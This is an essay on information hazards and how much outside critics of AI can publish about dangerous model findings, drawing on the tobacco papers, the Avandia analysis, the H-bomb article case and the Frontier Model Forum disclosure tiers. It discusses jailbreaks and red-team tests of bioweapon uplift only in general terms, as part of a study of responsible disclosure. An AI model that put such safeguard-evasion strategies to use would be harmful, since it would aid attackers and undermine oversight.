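# Information hazards and what outside critics of AI can publish

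## What did tobacco and drug critics publish, and why did it give them power?

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. For example, a guide to opening a particular make of lock is dangerous because it is accurate. Information hazards create a problem for outside critics of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the scientists, evaluators, journalists and campaign groups that scrutinise an AI developer without being part of it. A critic may find that an AI model can help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The obvious proof is the model's own answer, but publishing it may also give it to an attacker.

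Critics of the tobacco and drug industries seldom faced this choice, because their evidence didn't give readers a new way to hurt anyone. A professor who obtained a cigarette company's secret memos could put them in a library. A cardiologist who suspected a diabetes drug of causing heart attacks could publish the heart attack counts from 42 trials and leave the company to dispute them.

The comparison with AI requires a few terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer usually publishes a model report, also called a system card, which describes the model's tests and risks. Third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer, run some of those tests, often under contract and before release. On dangerous subjects they try to measure uplift, which is how much a tool increases a person's ability to cause harm compared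 with working without it. Developers also build in safeguards meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets an answer out of the model anyway. A critic's most persuasive evidence would therefore often be a jailbreak printed next to the answer it produced, which is also what an attacker would most want.

### The Brown and Williamson papers

On 12 May 1994 a box of about 4,000 pages of internal tobacco company papers reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and one of the best-known anti-smoking researchers. The sender gave his name as "Mr Butts", after a cigarette character in the comic strip *Doonesbury*. Glantz (1996) recalled in *Stubbing out the truth* that the box arrived as he was leaving to teach a biostatistics class.

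The papers came from Brown and Williamson, then the third-largest cigarette maker in the United States, and from its parent, British American Tobacco. A paralegal named Merrell Williams leaked them. Cummings and Pollay's *Exposing Mr Butts' tricks of the trade* describes how Brown and Williamson's law firm hired him in 1988 to search the company's files for anything that might hurt it in court. He kept copies when the firm laid him off in 1992. According to Glantz, the papers showed that the industry had known for thirty years that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer, and had hidden both facts. A month before the box arrived, the heads of the seven biggest tobacco companies had sworn to Congress that they did not believe either one.

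Much of what made the papers hard to suppress happened by accident, according to *The cigarette papers* (Weiner, 1996). Glantz's office was tiny and reporters kept asking to visit, so he moved the box to the university library's tobacco archive. The reading room could admit only one reader at a time. When the waiting list grew too long, the library's deputy director, Karen Butter, proposed scanning the pages onto a CD-ROM, and the library later decided to put them on the Web as well. Brown and Williamson learned of the collection only in January 1995, when a lawyer suing the company in Mississippi told the court that he didn't need to request the papers because anyone could read them in San Francisco.

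The company's head of litigation in the city came to the library in February with a team of investigators. She said the papers were stolen and demanded their return. She also wanted the library to close the collection to the public and hand over a list of everyone who had read it. The library refused, and the company sued. Her claim that the papers were stolen company property helped Glantz because it effectively confirmed they were genuine, which he could not prove by himself.

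The company had two difficulties in court. It still held the originals, so it had lost only secrecy. It was also asking for a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, because the library was about to publish the scans. American courts have been reluctant to grant such orders since the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. According to UCSF, the Superior Court ruled that the library should make the papers available, and the California Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal on 29 June 1995. The library began posting them within a day and had 8,000 pages online in six weeks. Readers requested more than 52,000 documents in the first five weeks.

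Three weeks after the ruling, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) devoted most of an issue to the papers. Its editors had sent the five articles to eight reviewers instead of the usual three. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the series, which drew on the leaked box and on papers from Congress and a former British American Tobacco officer. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) described what company staff researched and wrote about nicotine between 1962 and 1984. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examined how industry lawyers helped choose which scientific projects the industry funded. Every trustee of the American Medical Association signed an accompanying editorial that urged medical schools to refuse tobacco money.

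It was harder to find a publisher for a book. More than two dozen publishers turned it down, and an editor at one of them, the New Press, told Weiner that ten lawyers in a row had predicted that the company would sue whether or not it had grounds. The University of California Press accepted it, partly because the court ruling offered some protection.

The larger release came when the industry settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general and opened roughly 33 million pages to the public, at first only on paper in a Minneapolis warehouse. A later agreement between the major companies and a group of states put the collection on websites run by the companies. Glantz complained that the companies "had to work at making them as hard to use as they are", as the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported, and the companies were free to take the sites down in 2010. A $15 million grant paid for a permanent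 copy at UCSF.

### Rosiglitazone and the trial register

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone, which GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, went on the American market in 1999. Regulators had approved it because it lowered blood sugar, but nobody had established whether it also protected patients from heart disease, which causes most deaths among diabetics. By 2006 at least a million Americans were taking it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA to limit access to diabetes drug Avandia* (2010).

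The evidence that damaged Avandia became public because of a lawsuit about another GSK drug, the antidepressant Paxil. In June 2004 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued GSK for what he called "repeated and persistent fraud", as Dyer (2004) reported in *GlaxoSmithKline to set up comprehensive online clinical trials register*. Spitzer alleged that the company had buried trials in which Paxil failed to help children and adolescents. GSK settled in August for $2.5 million and a promise to post summaries of all its trials completed since late December 2000, plus each new trial within ten months of its end. GSK said it had meant to do this anyway. Pink Sheet's *GSK Settles On Paxil Data Disclosure* dates its announcement of a register to 18 June, ten weeks before the settlement but two weeks after Spitzer filed suit. Either way, the settlement made the register an obligation. The first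 results posted were from 65 trials of Avandia, according to KFF Health News' *GlaxoSmithKline To Begin Posting Clinical Trial Results Online Today*.

Three years later Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and his colleague Kathy Wolski used the register for *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death* (2007). They screened 116 trials and kept the 42 that had a randomised comparison group, ran for more than 24 weeks and reported at least one heart attack or cardiovascular death. The register had supplied 35 of the 42, and 26 of those 35 had never appeared in a journal. Without the register, more than half of the 42 trials would have been unavailable to them.

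Their headline result was an odds ratio for heart attack of 1.43, which means the odds were 43% higher for patients on the drug than for the comparison group. The odds of an event are the number of people who have it divided by the number who do not. When an event is rare, odds and ordinary risk are nearly the same, and heart attacks were rare here, at about 0.6% of patients according to NEJM Clinician. A 43% increase therefore comes to two or three extra heart attacks per thousand patients over the length of the trials. The added risk to one patient is small, but across a million patients it would mean two or three thousand extra heart attacks.

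Adding up the raw totals gives a misleading result because the trials were so unlike one another. The trials recorded 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 patients on other treatments, an odds ratio of about 0.94, slightly in the drug's favour. But most trials were short, had few heart attacks, and put more patients on rosiglitazone than on the alternative. One long trial, called ADOPT, had 2,895 patients on comparison drugs and 1,456 on rosiglitazone. The comparison patients were therefore observed for longer on average, which gave them more time to have a heart attack.

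Nissen and Wolski avoided this by comparing patients only within each trial and then combining the comparisons, using a technique known as the Peto method:

ln(odds ratio) = Σ(O − E) / ΣV

For each trial, O is the number of heart attacks among people on the drug, E is the number expected if the drug made no difference, and V measures how much O would vary around E by chance. Suppose 200 people in a trial take the drug, 100 take something else, and three people have heart attacks. If the drug made no difference, two of the three would be expected to be in the drug group. If all three are, that trial contributes an excess of one. Adding up the excesses over all 42 trials produced the 1.43.

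Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that their result was fragile. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 1.98, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no added risk to nearly double the risk. Reclassifying a few events could have shifted the interval. The odds ratio for cardiovascular death was 1.64, but its interval included 1.

*Setting the RECORD Straight* (Nissen, 2010) drew on internal GSK emails that a Senate committee had published that February. Before Nissen's confidential manuscript was published, a peer reviewer had faxed it to the company, against the journal's rules, and more than 40 GSK scientists and executives passed it around. Company statisticians found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". The head of research wrote that GSK, Nissen and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, had all arrived at similar estimates.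 Nissen is a party to the dispute, but these statements are the company's own.

The FDA added its most prominent label warning to Avandia in 2007, and sales began to fall. CNN's *Diabetes drug Avandia restricted by FDA* (2010) reports sales of more than $3 billion in 2006 and about $1.2 billion in 2009. In September 2010 European regulators moved to take the drug off the market, and the FDA limited it to patients whose diabetes other medicines could not control. The FDA's Janet Woodcock called this "a matter of prudence", and WBUR's *U.S. Restricts, E.U. Bans Controversial Diabetes Pill* (2010) quotes her as saying there was still considerable uncertainty about whether the signal was valid.

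In November 2013 the FDA concluded that recent data showed no increase in heart attacks with rosiglitazone compared with the standard diabetes drugs. It relied mainly on RECORD, GSK's own large trial of the drug's effect on the heart. Nissen had attacked the trial at length, arguing that it had found suspiciously few heart attacks and that 40% of the rosiglitazone patients had stopped taking the drug by the end, which would hide any harm. HCPLive's *FDA Reduces Restrictions on Diabetes Medication Rosiglitazone* quotes the agency's statement that the data "do not confirm the signal" of 2007. The FDA removed the prescribing restrictions, and in December 2015 it ended what remained of the drug's special safety programme (FDA 2015).

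Joshua Wallach of Yale and his colleagues later obtained the records of individual patients from 33 trials and published *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020). They found a clear increase in heart failure. Every analysis also estimated a higher risk of heart attack, but the strength of the evidence varied, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's summary, also titled *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*. The fairest verdict on the 2007 paper is probably that it raised a reasonable alarm, but its central number was too uncertain to justify how heavily people relied on it.

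### Public Citizen's petitions

Public Citizen's Health Research Group, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the physician Sidney Wolfe founded in 1971, routinely did the same sort of work as Nissen's paper. Its main tool is the citizen petition, a formal request that the FDA files on a public docket and has to answer. A typical petition asks for a ban or a stronger warning and cites the trials and injury reports behind the request, so that the manufacturer, the agency and any interested doctor can check the same references. The group petitioned against rosiglitazone in 2008. It also sued the FDA for data, and in 1983 a federal appeals court ruling on one of these suits adopted a narrow definition of "trade secret" that did not cover safety test results, although companies could still argue that such results were confidential for commercial reasons.

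The petitions do not always succeed, and the FDA never withdrew rosiglitazone. But when the agency refuses a petition, it must give its reasons publicly, and the group can then dispute them.

### What publication did for the critics

Publication put pressure on people with power. Cummings and Pollay report that President Clinton credited the published summaries of the tobacco papers with influencing his decision to regulate nicotine as a drug. Lawyers also used the documents, because the central question in the smokers' lawsuits was what the companies knew and when. There is a good objection to giving JAMA too much credit. *AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995), a commentary in *The Lancet*, pointed out that most of the findings had been in the national press a year earlier. The *New York Times* reporter who broke the story had seen about a tenth of what Glantz received. So a partial leak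 through a trusted newspaper was enough to start a scandal, and full publication mattered more for the lawsuits and scholarship that followed.

Pressure also works whether or not the critic is right. Sales of Avandia fell by more than half before regulators had settled whether the drug caused heart attacks, and little of its market was left by the time the FDA eased its restrictions.

Open evidence also let people challenge and correct published claims. The drug's defenders could see which trials Nissen and Wolski had included, object to the method and point to the RECORD trial. Nissen could explain in print why he distrusted RECORD, and Wallach's team could redo the analysis with better data thirteen years later. The tobacco papers were used mostly to confirm earlier findings and make new ones. Researchers who had no part in the original leak searched the Minnesota files and found, among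 other things, that industry scientists had understood how smokers of "light" cigarettes compensate by taking bigger puffs and blocking the filter's vent holes.

Publication also meant that readers didn't have to take the critic's word, which mattered when critics came under attack. A week after the JAMA articles appeared, the House Appropriations Committee, whose staff director had once lobbied for Philip Morris, moved to cancel Glantz's federal research grant. Landman and Glantz describe this as part of a wider pattern in which the industry sued researchers and worked to cut off their funding. These attacks didn't change the documents in the archive. Nissen could be suspected of a conflict of interest, because his research centre took money from many drug companies, including Takeda, whose drug Actos competed directly with Avandia. He disclosed this and said he had companies give his consulting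 fees to charity. Readers who still distrusted him could download the trial summaries from GSK's website and repeat the calculation.

Nissen and Wolski did not publish any patient records, because they never saw any. They worked from summary tables, which did not show when a heart attack happened or whether a patient who had one also died. They complained of this in the paper and asked GSK to give the full data to an independent academic centre. The missing data turned out to matter. *Individual patient data analysis firms up rosiglitazone safety verdict* (McDermid, 2020) reports that Wallach's team found the number of events in the published trials did not always match the number in the patient-level data. Patients have a strong claim to keep their medical records private, though opponents of pollution rules have attacked research that relies on private health data as "secret science". Readers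 in 2007 could check Nissen and Wolski's arithmetic, but they had to trust GSK's count of heart attacks.

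## Which findings about AI are too dangerous to publish, and in how much detail?

Unlike Nissen and Wolski, who had no patient records to withhold, a critic who gets an AI model to help with a weapon has the evidence and must decide how much of it to publish. That depends on how the evidence could do harm, a problem that philosophers and biologists worked on before AI critics did.

### How true information does harm

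The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines the term to include true information that has not spread but might, so a finding can be hazardous before a critic publishes it. A critic who wrongly announces that a model can design a weapon may do damage, but the claim is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense because it is false.

Bostrom listed several ways information can create risk, and four of them matter for AI. One is the data hazard, which comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. If an AI model gives correct instructions for making a weapon, those instructions are a data hazard.

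An idea hazard is a general idea that can be dangerous to spread even without details. The idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission was enough for a well-prepared physicist to start work on one, and sometimes just learning that something is possible helps. In AI, an example is a general strategy for getting past a model's safeguards, which a competent reader could turn into a working jailbreak.

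An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. An attacker has many possible ways of doing harm and doesn't know which are worth the effort, so experts who publicly worry about one of them help him choose. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that they thought the weapons useful, and developed its own. American concern about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme.

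Bostrom's template hazard is the least obvious of the four. It comes from an example that people can copy, such as a firm's way of organising its work or a bad role model. A detailed account of how a skilled tester spent a week on an AI model might pose this hazard. No single line would be dangerous, but a beginner could learn from it how to divide up the job and when to try something else.

Hiding an idea carelessly can also backfire, because an adversary who notices may infer that the idea is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a British spy's memoir that he calls rather dull but that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. So a critic who announces that she has a discovery too terrible to describe has already hinted to adversaries that there is something worth finding.

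### Weighing a finding

Bostrom set out to catalogue these harms and did not weigh them against the benefits of openness. Lewis and colleagues, biosecurity researchers at Oxford and Johns Hopkins, come closer to a method for deciding what to publish. They argue that nobody can draw up a clean blacklist of dangerous biology, because the same finding can help a vaccine researcher and an attacker. They suggest asking how much a finding adds to what is already widely available, and how much it would help good and bad actors. For AI, it also matters whether anyone can fix the weakness that a finding reveals.

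How much information helps an attacker depends on what he lacks. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. One piece helps little while many others are missing, and the hardest piece helps the most, even if it is a practical skill and not a laboratory result. Information is also more dangerous when it can replace something the attacker lacks, such as money or equipment. A capable AI model fits that description fairly well, since a beginner would mainly want it as a substitute for an expert.

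The number and skill of the likely attackers matter too. Publishing an easy discovery does little harm if the attackers are a few expert teams, because they would make it anyway. It may do more harm if they are numerous and unskilled, because most of them would never make it on their own. Anyone with an account can use a public chatbot, so a simple jailbreak may be worth keeping quiet even though an expert would find it in an afternoon.

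Secrecy can badly hurt defenders. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and a journal let them withhold its genetic sequence as a precaution. This limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the organism, they found that, contrary to the original report, an existing antitoxin did work. Withholding the sequence had made the error harder to discover. An AI critic who withholds evidence also risks being wrong for longer.

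Lewis and colleagues think the risks of publishing outweigh the benefits when the worst case is bad enough. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that a modified mouse virus killed vaccinated mice, raising fears that someone could modify smallpox in the same way. The toxin might have become a terror weapon, but a vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so the arguments for publishing have to be stronger.

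A developer that runs a model on its own computers can usually fix a jailbreak by changing the safeguards, after which a published account of it is much less useful. Nobody can do this for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. If a critic has printed the dangerous answer itself, a fix doesn't make that answer any less useful to an attacker.

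Critics will often be unsure how dangerous their findings are. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. But they add that information that clarifies the size of a hazard is very valuable, and a careful test of an AI model provides such information.

### One invented finding at five levels of detail

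Suppose a small research group tests Q, a hypothetical commercial chatbot. With a certain jailbreak, Q coaches a beginner through a difficult laboratory step towards a biological weapon. Two specialists confirm that the coaching is correct, and they can't find its equivalent online.

The group could publish one sentence saying that an unnamed AI model gave dangerous help with a biological weapon. Attackers would gain almost nothing, because developers already say publicly that they test for this ability. But the public would get a warning without evidence, and every developer could assume it was about another company's model.

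Naming Q and publishing a result, such as correct help in 14 of 20 attempts, puts pressure on one company because journalists, regulators and customers know whom to question. Attackers also learn which chatbot to try first, which is an attention hazard. That hazard is greatest if Q is much worse than its competitors, which is also when the public has the most reason to want the name.

The group could then describe the test, including who the testers were, how the specialists graded the answers, how well a comparison group did with only a search engine, and a sample question with the dangerous words blacked out. Scientists gain the most from this, because they can judge whether the group measured uplift or merely collected frightening text. Attackers learn little beyond how much persistence it took to get the answers. For most findings, this level of detail is probably the best balance between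 informing scientists and helping attackers.

The balance changes once the group explains how the jailbreak worked and which step Q helped with. Other developers can then look for the same hole and independent testers can repeat the experiment, but attackers can repeat it too. Until the hole is fixed, they can use the explanation to get the same help. After a fix, the jailbreak no longer works on Q, though it may still work on other companies' models or on open-weight ones.

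Finally, the group could publish the full transcript. Readers could see what Q answered, and specialists everywhere could check whether it was right, but an attacker would no longer need Q. The group could instead show the transcript privately to Q's developer, a government laboratory and a few outside specialists. They would then have most of what they need to act, but sceptical members of the public would have no proof to examine.

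### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

Evaluators have a published guide for deciding what to report from tests of whether AI models could help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, issued *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* on 18 March 2025 after discussions with experts. It covers 18 kinds of information and marks eight of them as depending on the result of the test.

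| Tier | Who may see it | Tier does not depend on the result | Tier may depend on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; broad methods; methods for public benchmarks; participants' background; results on public benchmarks; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; analysis methods; main findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other AI developers | In-depth methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis of results; methods of enhancing the model |
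| 3 | Those responsible for safeguards, such as the developer and sometimes government agencies | Training data; private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities |

The Forum starts from precaution, so it advises evaluators to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this won't create an information or attention hazard. For example, a report on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) should include one sample question, but without sensitive details such as the name of a virus.

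Testers often give a model extra training or tools to find out what it can do. Many experts wanted evaluators to publish how they did this so that others could reproduce the results, but there was too little consensus to put these methods in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests publishing a rough measure of effort, such as the number of hours spent.

Specific vulnerabilities stay private until the developer has patched them or a preset time has passed (the Forum gives 12 months as an example). In the meantime, an evaluator may tell a trusted network that some model is exploitable, without naming the model or the method. The invented group would give its jailbreak to Q's developer and wait. It could publish most of its test design, but in-depth methods belong in the trusted tier, and the Forum suggests either limiting uplift studies to that tier or keeping them private.

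It is less clear whether the group could name Q. The Forum advises evaluators to name a model that is already publicly available, because outside security experts can then help. But in the same document it advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. Outside critics mostly test models that are already on sale, so both pieces of advice apply to them.

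The starred items also lead to fuller disclosure of reassuring results than of alarming ones. Some experts told the Forum that evaluators should be more open about every category when they claim that a model *lacks* a dangerous ability, because such a test has found little for an attacker to use and outsiders need detail to check a claim of safety. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like an overall risk level.

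Publishing dangerous findings in less detail than reassuring ones makes sense as security advice, and it exposes developers' reassuring claims to the most scrutiny. But a critic who finds that a model is dangerous can then publish less detail than a developer who finds that it is safe. The equivalent in medicine would be a company printing its full trial whenever a drug looked harmless, while Nissen could print only the words "high risk". The rule also reveals some of what it is meant to hide, because a reader who knows it can guess from a report with unusually little detail that the result was bad.

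The organisations behind the guide are themselves AI developers. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a firm can join only if it shows that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. That excludes nearly every outside critic. The six board members named in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) come from the same six companies, and most of them work on policy or public affairs. The companies do have relevant expertise, and the Forum requires members to support third-party evaluations. But the guide gives the developer of a faulty model private notice of the fault, while its examples of trusted networks do not include journalists or campaign groups. (Evaluators who work with developers also follow rules on redaction, the removal of parts of a document before publication, which a later section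 covers.)

The Forum called the tiers preliminary and expected to revise them. Its list of *Publications*, which runs to July 2026, shows no later version.

### Why ten careful critics are riskier than one

Several critics may make the same discovery independently, and it becomes public as soon as any one of them publishes it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this leads critics to publish too much even when everyone means well.

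Suppose that publishing a finding would do more harm than good, and give it a true value of −1. Each critic estimates the value honestly but makes a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a standard error of 1. She publishes if her estimate is above zero, so she gets it wrong when her error is greater than +1:

p = 1 − F(1) ≈ 0.16

Here F(1) is the probability that the error is below 1, which is about 0.84. A lone critic therefore publishes wrongly 16% of the time. With N critics, the finding stays private only if all of them hold back, so the probability that at least one publishes is:

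P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The chance that at least one critic publishes is about 50% with four critics and 82% with ten. None of the ten is reckless or selfish, and their estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic critic decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Australian landowner Thomas Austin, who imported rabbits in 1859, believing that a few could do little harm.

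The 82% figure depends on the critics making independent errors. Real critics read the same papers and talk to one another, so their mistakes will tend to coincide and the true figure should be lower. If they all made the same mistake, it would fall back to 16%.

Critics who know about the curse can correct for it by pooling their reasoning, though that is awkward when sharing the finding is itself the danger. They could also require a higher estimated value before publishing, as a sensible bidder at an auction bids below her estimate of the lot's value. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that, if initiatives are as likely to be good as bad and vary in value about as much as the errors do, each of four people should act only when her estimate exceeds 1. For the finding worth −1, this threshold cuts the risk of wrongful publication from about 50% to 9%. A finding worth +1 would still be published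 94% of the time.

Voting is safer still, at least in theory. If publication needed six votes out of ten, the harmful finding would be published about once in 500 attempts. A critic who can't organise a vote can imagine one and act on the likely result. Institutions can also involve an independent reviewer in the decision. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed this in its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Under the framework, researchers would score a project's hazard for probability and impact on five-point scales, and a high score could lead to limits on publishing the methods or data.

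But giving more people a veto creates the opposite problem. Bostrom and colleagues note that the mathematics is the same, with the sign reversed, when any one member of a group can block an action. If publishing is worth +1 and ten people each have a veto, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them will wrongly block publication. A critic who needs approval from a funder, a lawyer, a university and the developer faces this problem.

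Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own argument. If Daniel Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone with clearance to read the Pentagon Papers, he would probably have concluded that he shouldn't leak them. A vote in the law firm that handled Brown and Williamson's files would surely have gone against Merrell Williams leaking them too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, takes up this concession and uses the historical record to defend unilateral action.

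Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the leaks that turned out well, and that a fairer imaginary vote might include the public. They also suggest that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of defiance. That last answer could justify a good deal of whistleblowing. Whether it would justify a critic publishing a dangerous transcript depends on whether AI critics today are too timid or too bold, which can't be determined from the model.

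### What biosecurity experts think about secrecy

Biosecurity experts disagree about this too. *Anonymous answers*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, collects 11 interview replies from these experts, several of whom argue that their field is too secretive. One found it hard even to define the problem they were supposed to solve, because colleagues wouldn't describe it. Another complained that the American government withholds some of the sequences it considers dangerous from the people who check orders for synthetic DNA. A third thought that a few people had used information hazards to gain influence, and that their judgement wasn't good enough to deserve such trust.

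Other experts want more restraint. One was irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it, but also found the field's secrecy irritating at times. Another, who pointed out that the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was among the best-kept secrets of the early 1940s, would go public only when there was no other way to reach the people who need to know. Two more decide case by case, depending on the audience and whether it can do anything about the problem.

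The two sides can draw different lessons from the same event. Scientists built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published their methods. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, describes how press coverage then spelled out the implications and spread them efficiently. One of the anonymous experts had also studied the horsepox work and concluded that the danger needed more publicity, because governments were neglecting it and could act. Esvelt used the episode to argue publicly for better screening of DNA orders, so even the case for caution needed some publicity.

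Much of the disagreement is about what attackers could do with a published paper. Experts who favour openness tend to think that anyone able to use a dangerous paper could have found it unaided, and that anyone else would fail in the laboratory. One argued that describing the real difficulties discourages amateurs, while dramatic stories about billions of deaths attract them. Al-Qaeda's history offers some support to both sides. According to the RAND preprint, its deputy leader started a weapons programme after studying Western biomedical publications, and the group used that literature to build a crude laboratory, but the planned large-scale attack never happened.

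Another expert admitted to having no good numbers on how likely malicious people are to try. AI makes this lack of data more important, because the case for openness relies heavily on unskilled attackers staying unskilled. A critic who finds that a model gives beginners real help has evidence against that assumption, and so has more reason than a biologist to be careful with the details.

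## What happened when earlier critics' findings could have helped attackers?

Arguments about secrecy in biology depend heavily on guesses about attackers. Four older disputes offer better evidence because their outcomes are now at least partly clear. In each, someone wanted to publish a finding and American officials objected that it could help a hostile government or a terrorist. One dispute involved an anti-nuclear writer, and another involved campaigners worried about chemical plants. The other two involved scientists who were not critics in the ordinary sense but wanted governments to prepare for a threat, and who faced the same decision about how much detail to publish.

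### A magazine article about the hydrogen bomb

Howard Morland, a freelance writer who opposed nuclear weapons, planned a slide show about the American weapons industry. It would include a diagram of a hydrogen bomb in which each major part carried the logo of the company that made it. Morland (1999) recalled in *The Holocaust Bomb* that he started his research before learning that the design was still secret. He collected encyclopedia articles, which contradicted one another, and needed a few months to fill in the gaps. He came to believe that bomb secrets were a hoax that weapons insiders used to dismiss outsiders' opinions.

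*The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, assigned Howard Morland an article about the hydrogen bomb. On 27 February 1979 the magazine's managing editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that much of it was secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, everything about the design of nuclear weapons is secret until the government declassifies it, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The officials said they didn't want to stop the whole article and offered to help rewrite the secret passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

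According to the opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), from the federal district court in western Wisconsin, the government admitted that some of Morland's facts were already public. It argued that others were not, and that public facts could become dangerous once somebody selected and combined the right ones. Hans Bethe, a physicist from the original design team, swore that the published literature did not contain the design. The magazine's side answered that any diligent person could find the material, and that other countries already had it or could get it.

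Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get its bomb sooner. Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, which he thought could later be repaired, while wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. He called this a "disparity of risk", and on 26 March he issued an injunction that he believed was the first of its kind in American history.

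Warren's argument resembles the case for caution that Lewis and colleagues make about biology. Its obvious weakness is that Warren compares how bad the two outcomes would be but says little about how likely they are. A government can nearly always describe a worst case, and if that case is nuclear war, even a tiny probability seems to justify an injunction.

His other argument was stronger. He saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy, and a reader can follow an argument against secrecy without learning how the bomb works. But Morland was also claiming that an outsider with no access to secrets could work out the design, and he could fully prove this only by revealing the design. A critic who says that an AI model will give a beginner dangerous instructions is in much the same position.

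The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, suggested that the parties settle out of court. It warned in its brief that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as genetic engineering. Warren offered to appoint a panel of five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two representatives of the media, who would spend ten days on the disputed deletions. He gave both sides until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. They didn't agree, and he issued the injunction.

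In June 1979 *The Progressive* asked Judge Warren to lift the injunction against its article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The magazine's lawyers had learned that the government had declassified two secret weapons reports by mistake, and that both had sat on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. The government conceded that one of them contained the essential secret. In his opinion that month in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren ruled that a clerical error did not make the reports public in law. He also dismissed a set of newspaper and magazine articles about the design as too vague to matter. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* had published its articles in the context of the lawsuit, so the government's attempt to suppress one account of the design was prompting journalists to write others.

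The injunction covered only the people and the magazine named in it. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote a letter about the bomb. The government classified the letter and obtained a restraining order against Berkeley's student newspaper, *The Daily Californian*. On 16 September *The Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, printed the letter in full, according to *Wrestling with Leviathan*, a later account by Knoll, the editor of *The Progressive*. The Justice Department dropped both cases the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. By then *The Progressive* had spent $150,000 on lawyers. Energy officials suspected that somebody had leaked material from the secret court filings, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from that week. If so, the lawsuit would have helped to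 spread the secret.

*The Progressive* printed Morland's article in November without changes. He complained twenty years later that most people who remembered the case thought he had published instructions for building a bomb in a garage. A television news anchor had described the article in roughly those words on the night of the first court order. The dispute made him famous but drew attention away from his argument about the weapons industry.

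The years after 1979 show, at most, that Morland's article did not quickly produce new hydrogen-bomb states, which is the danger the cabinet secretaries had described in court. Morland pointed out about 24 years after publication that the world still had only the five acknowledged hydrogen-bomb powers it had in 1979. The physicist Freeman Dyson had first told him that millions of people would suffer, but changed his mind. In a 1984 book, Dyson suggested that publication had taken the glamour out of weapons design, so the best scientists would no longer compete at it. Morland is not a neutral witness, and Dyson's theory is hard to test. North Korea has since claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb, and the public record doesn't show what its scientists learned from open sources.

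### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

The Clean Air Act of 1990 required American plants that handled dangerous chemicals to write risk management plans, including estimates of the damage and injury that the worst possible accident would cause. The government expected plans for roughly 66,000 sites, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intended to put them on its website, as community groups wanted.

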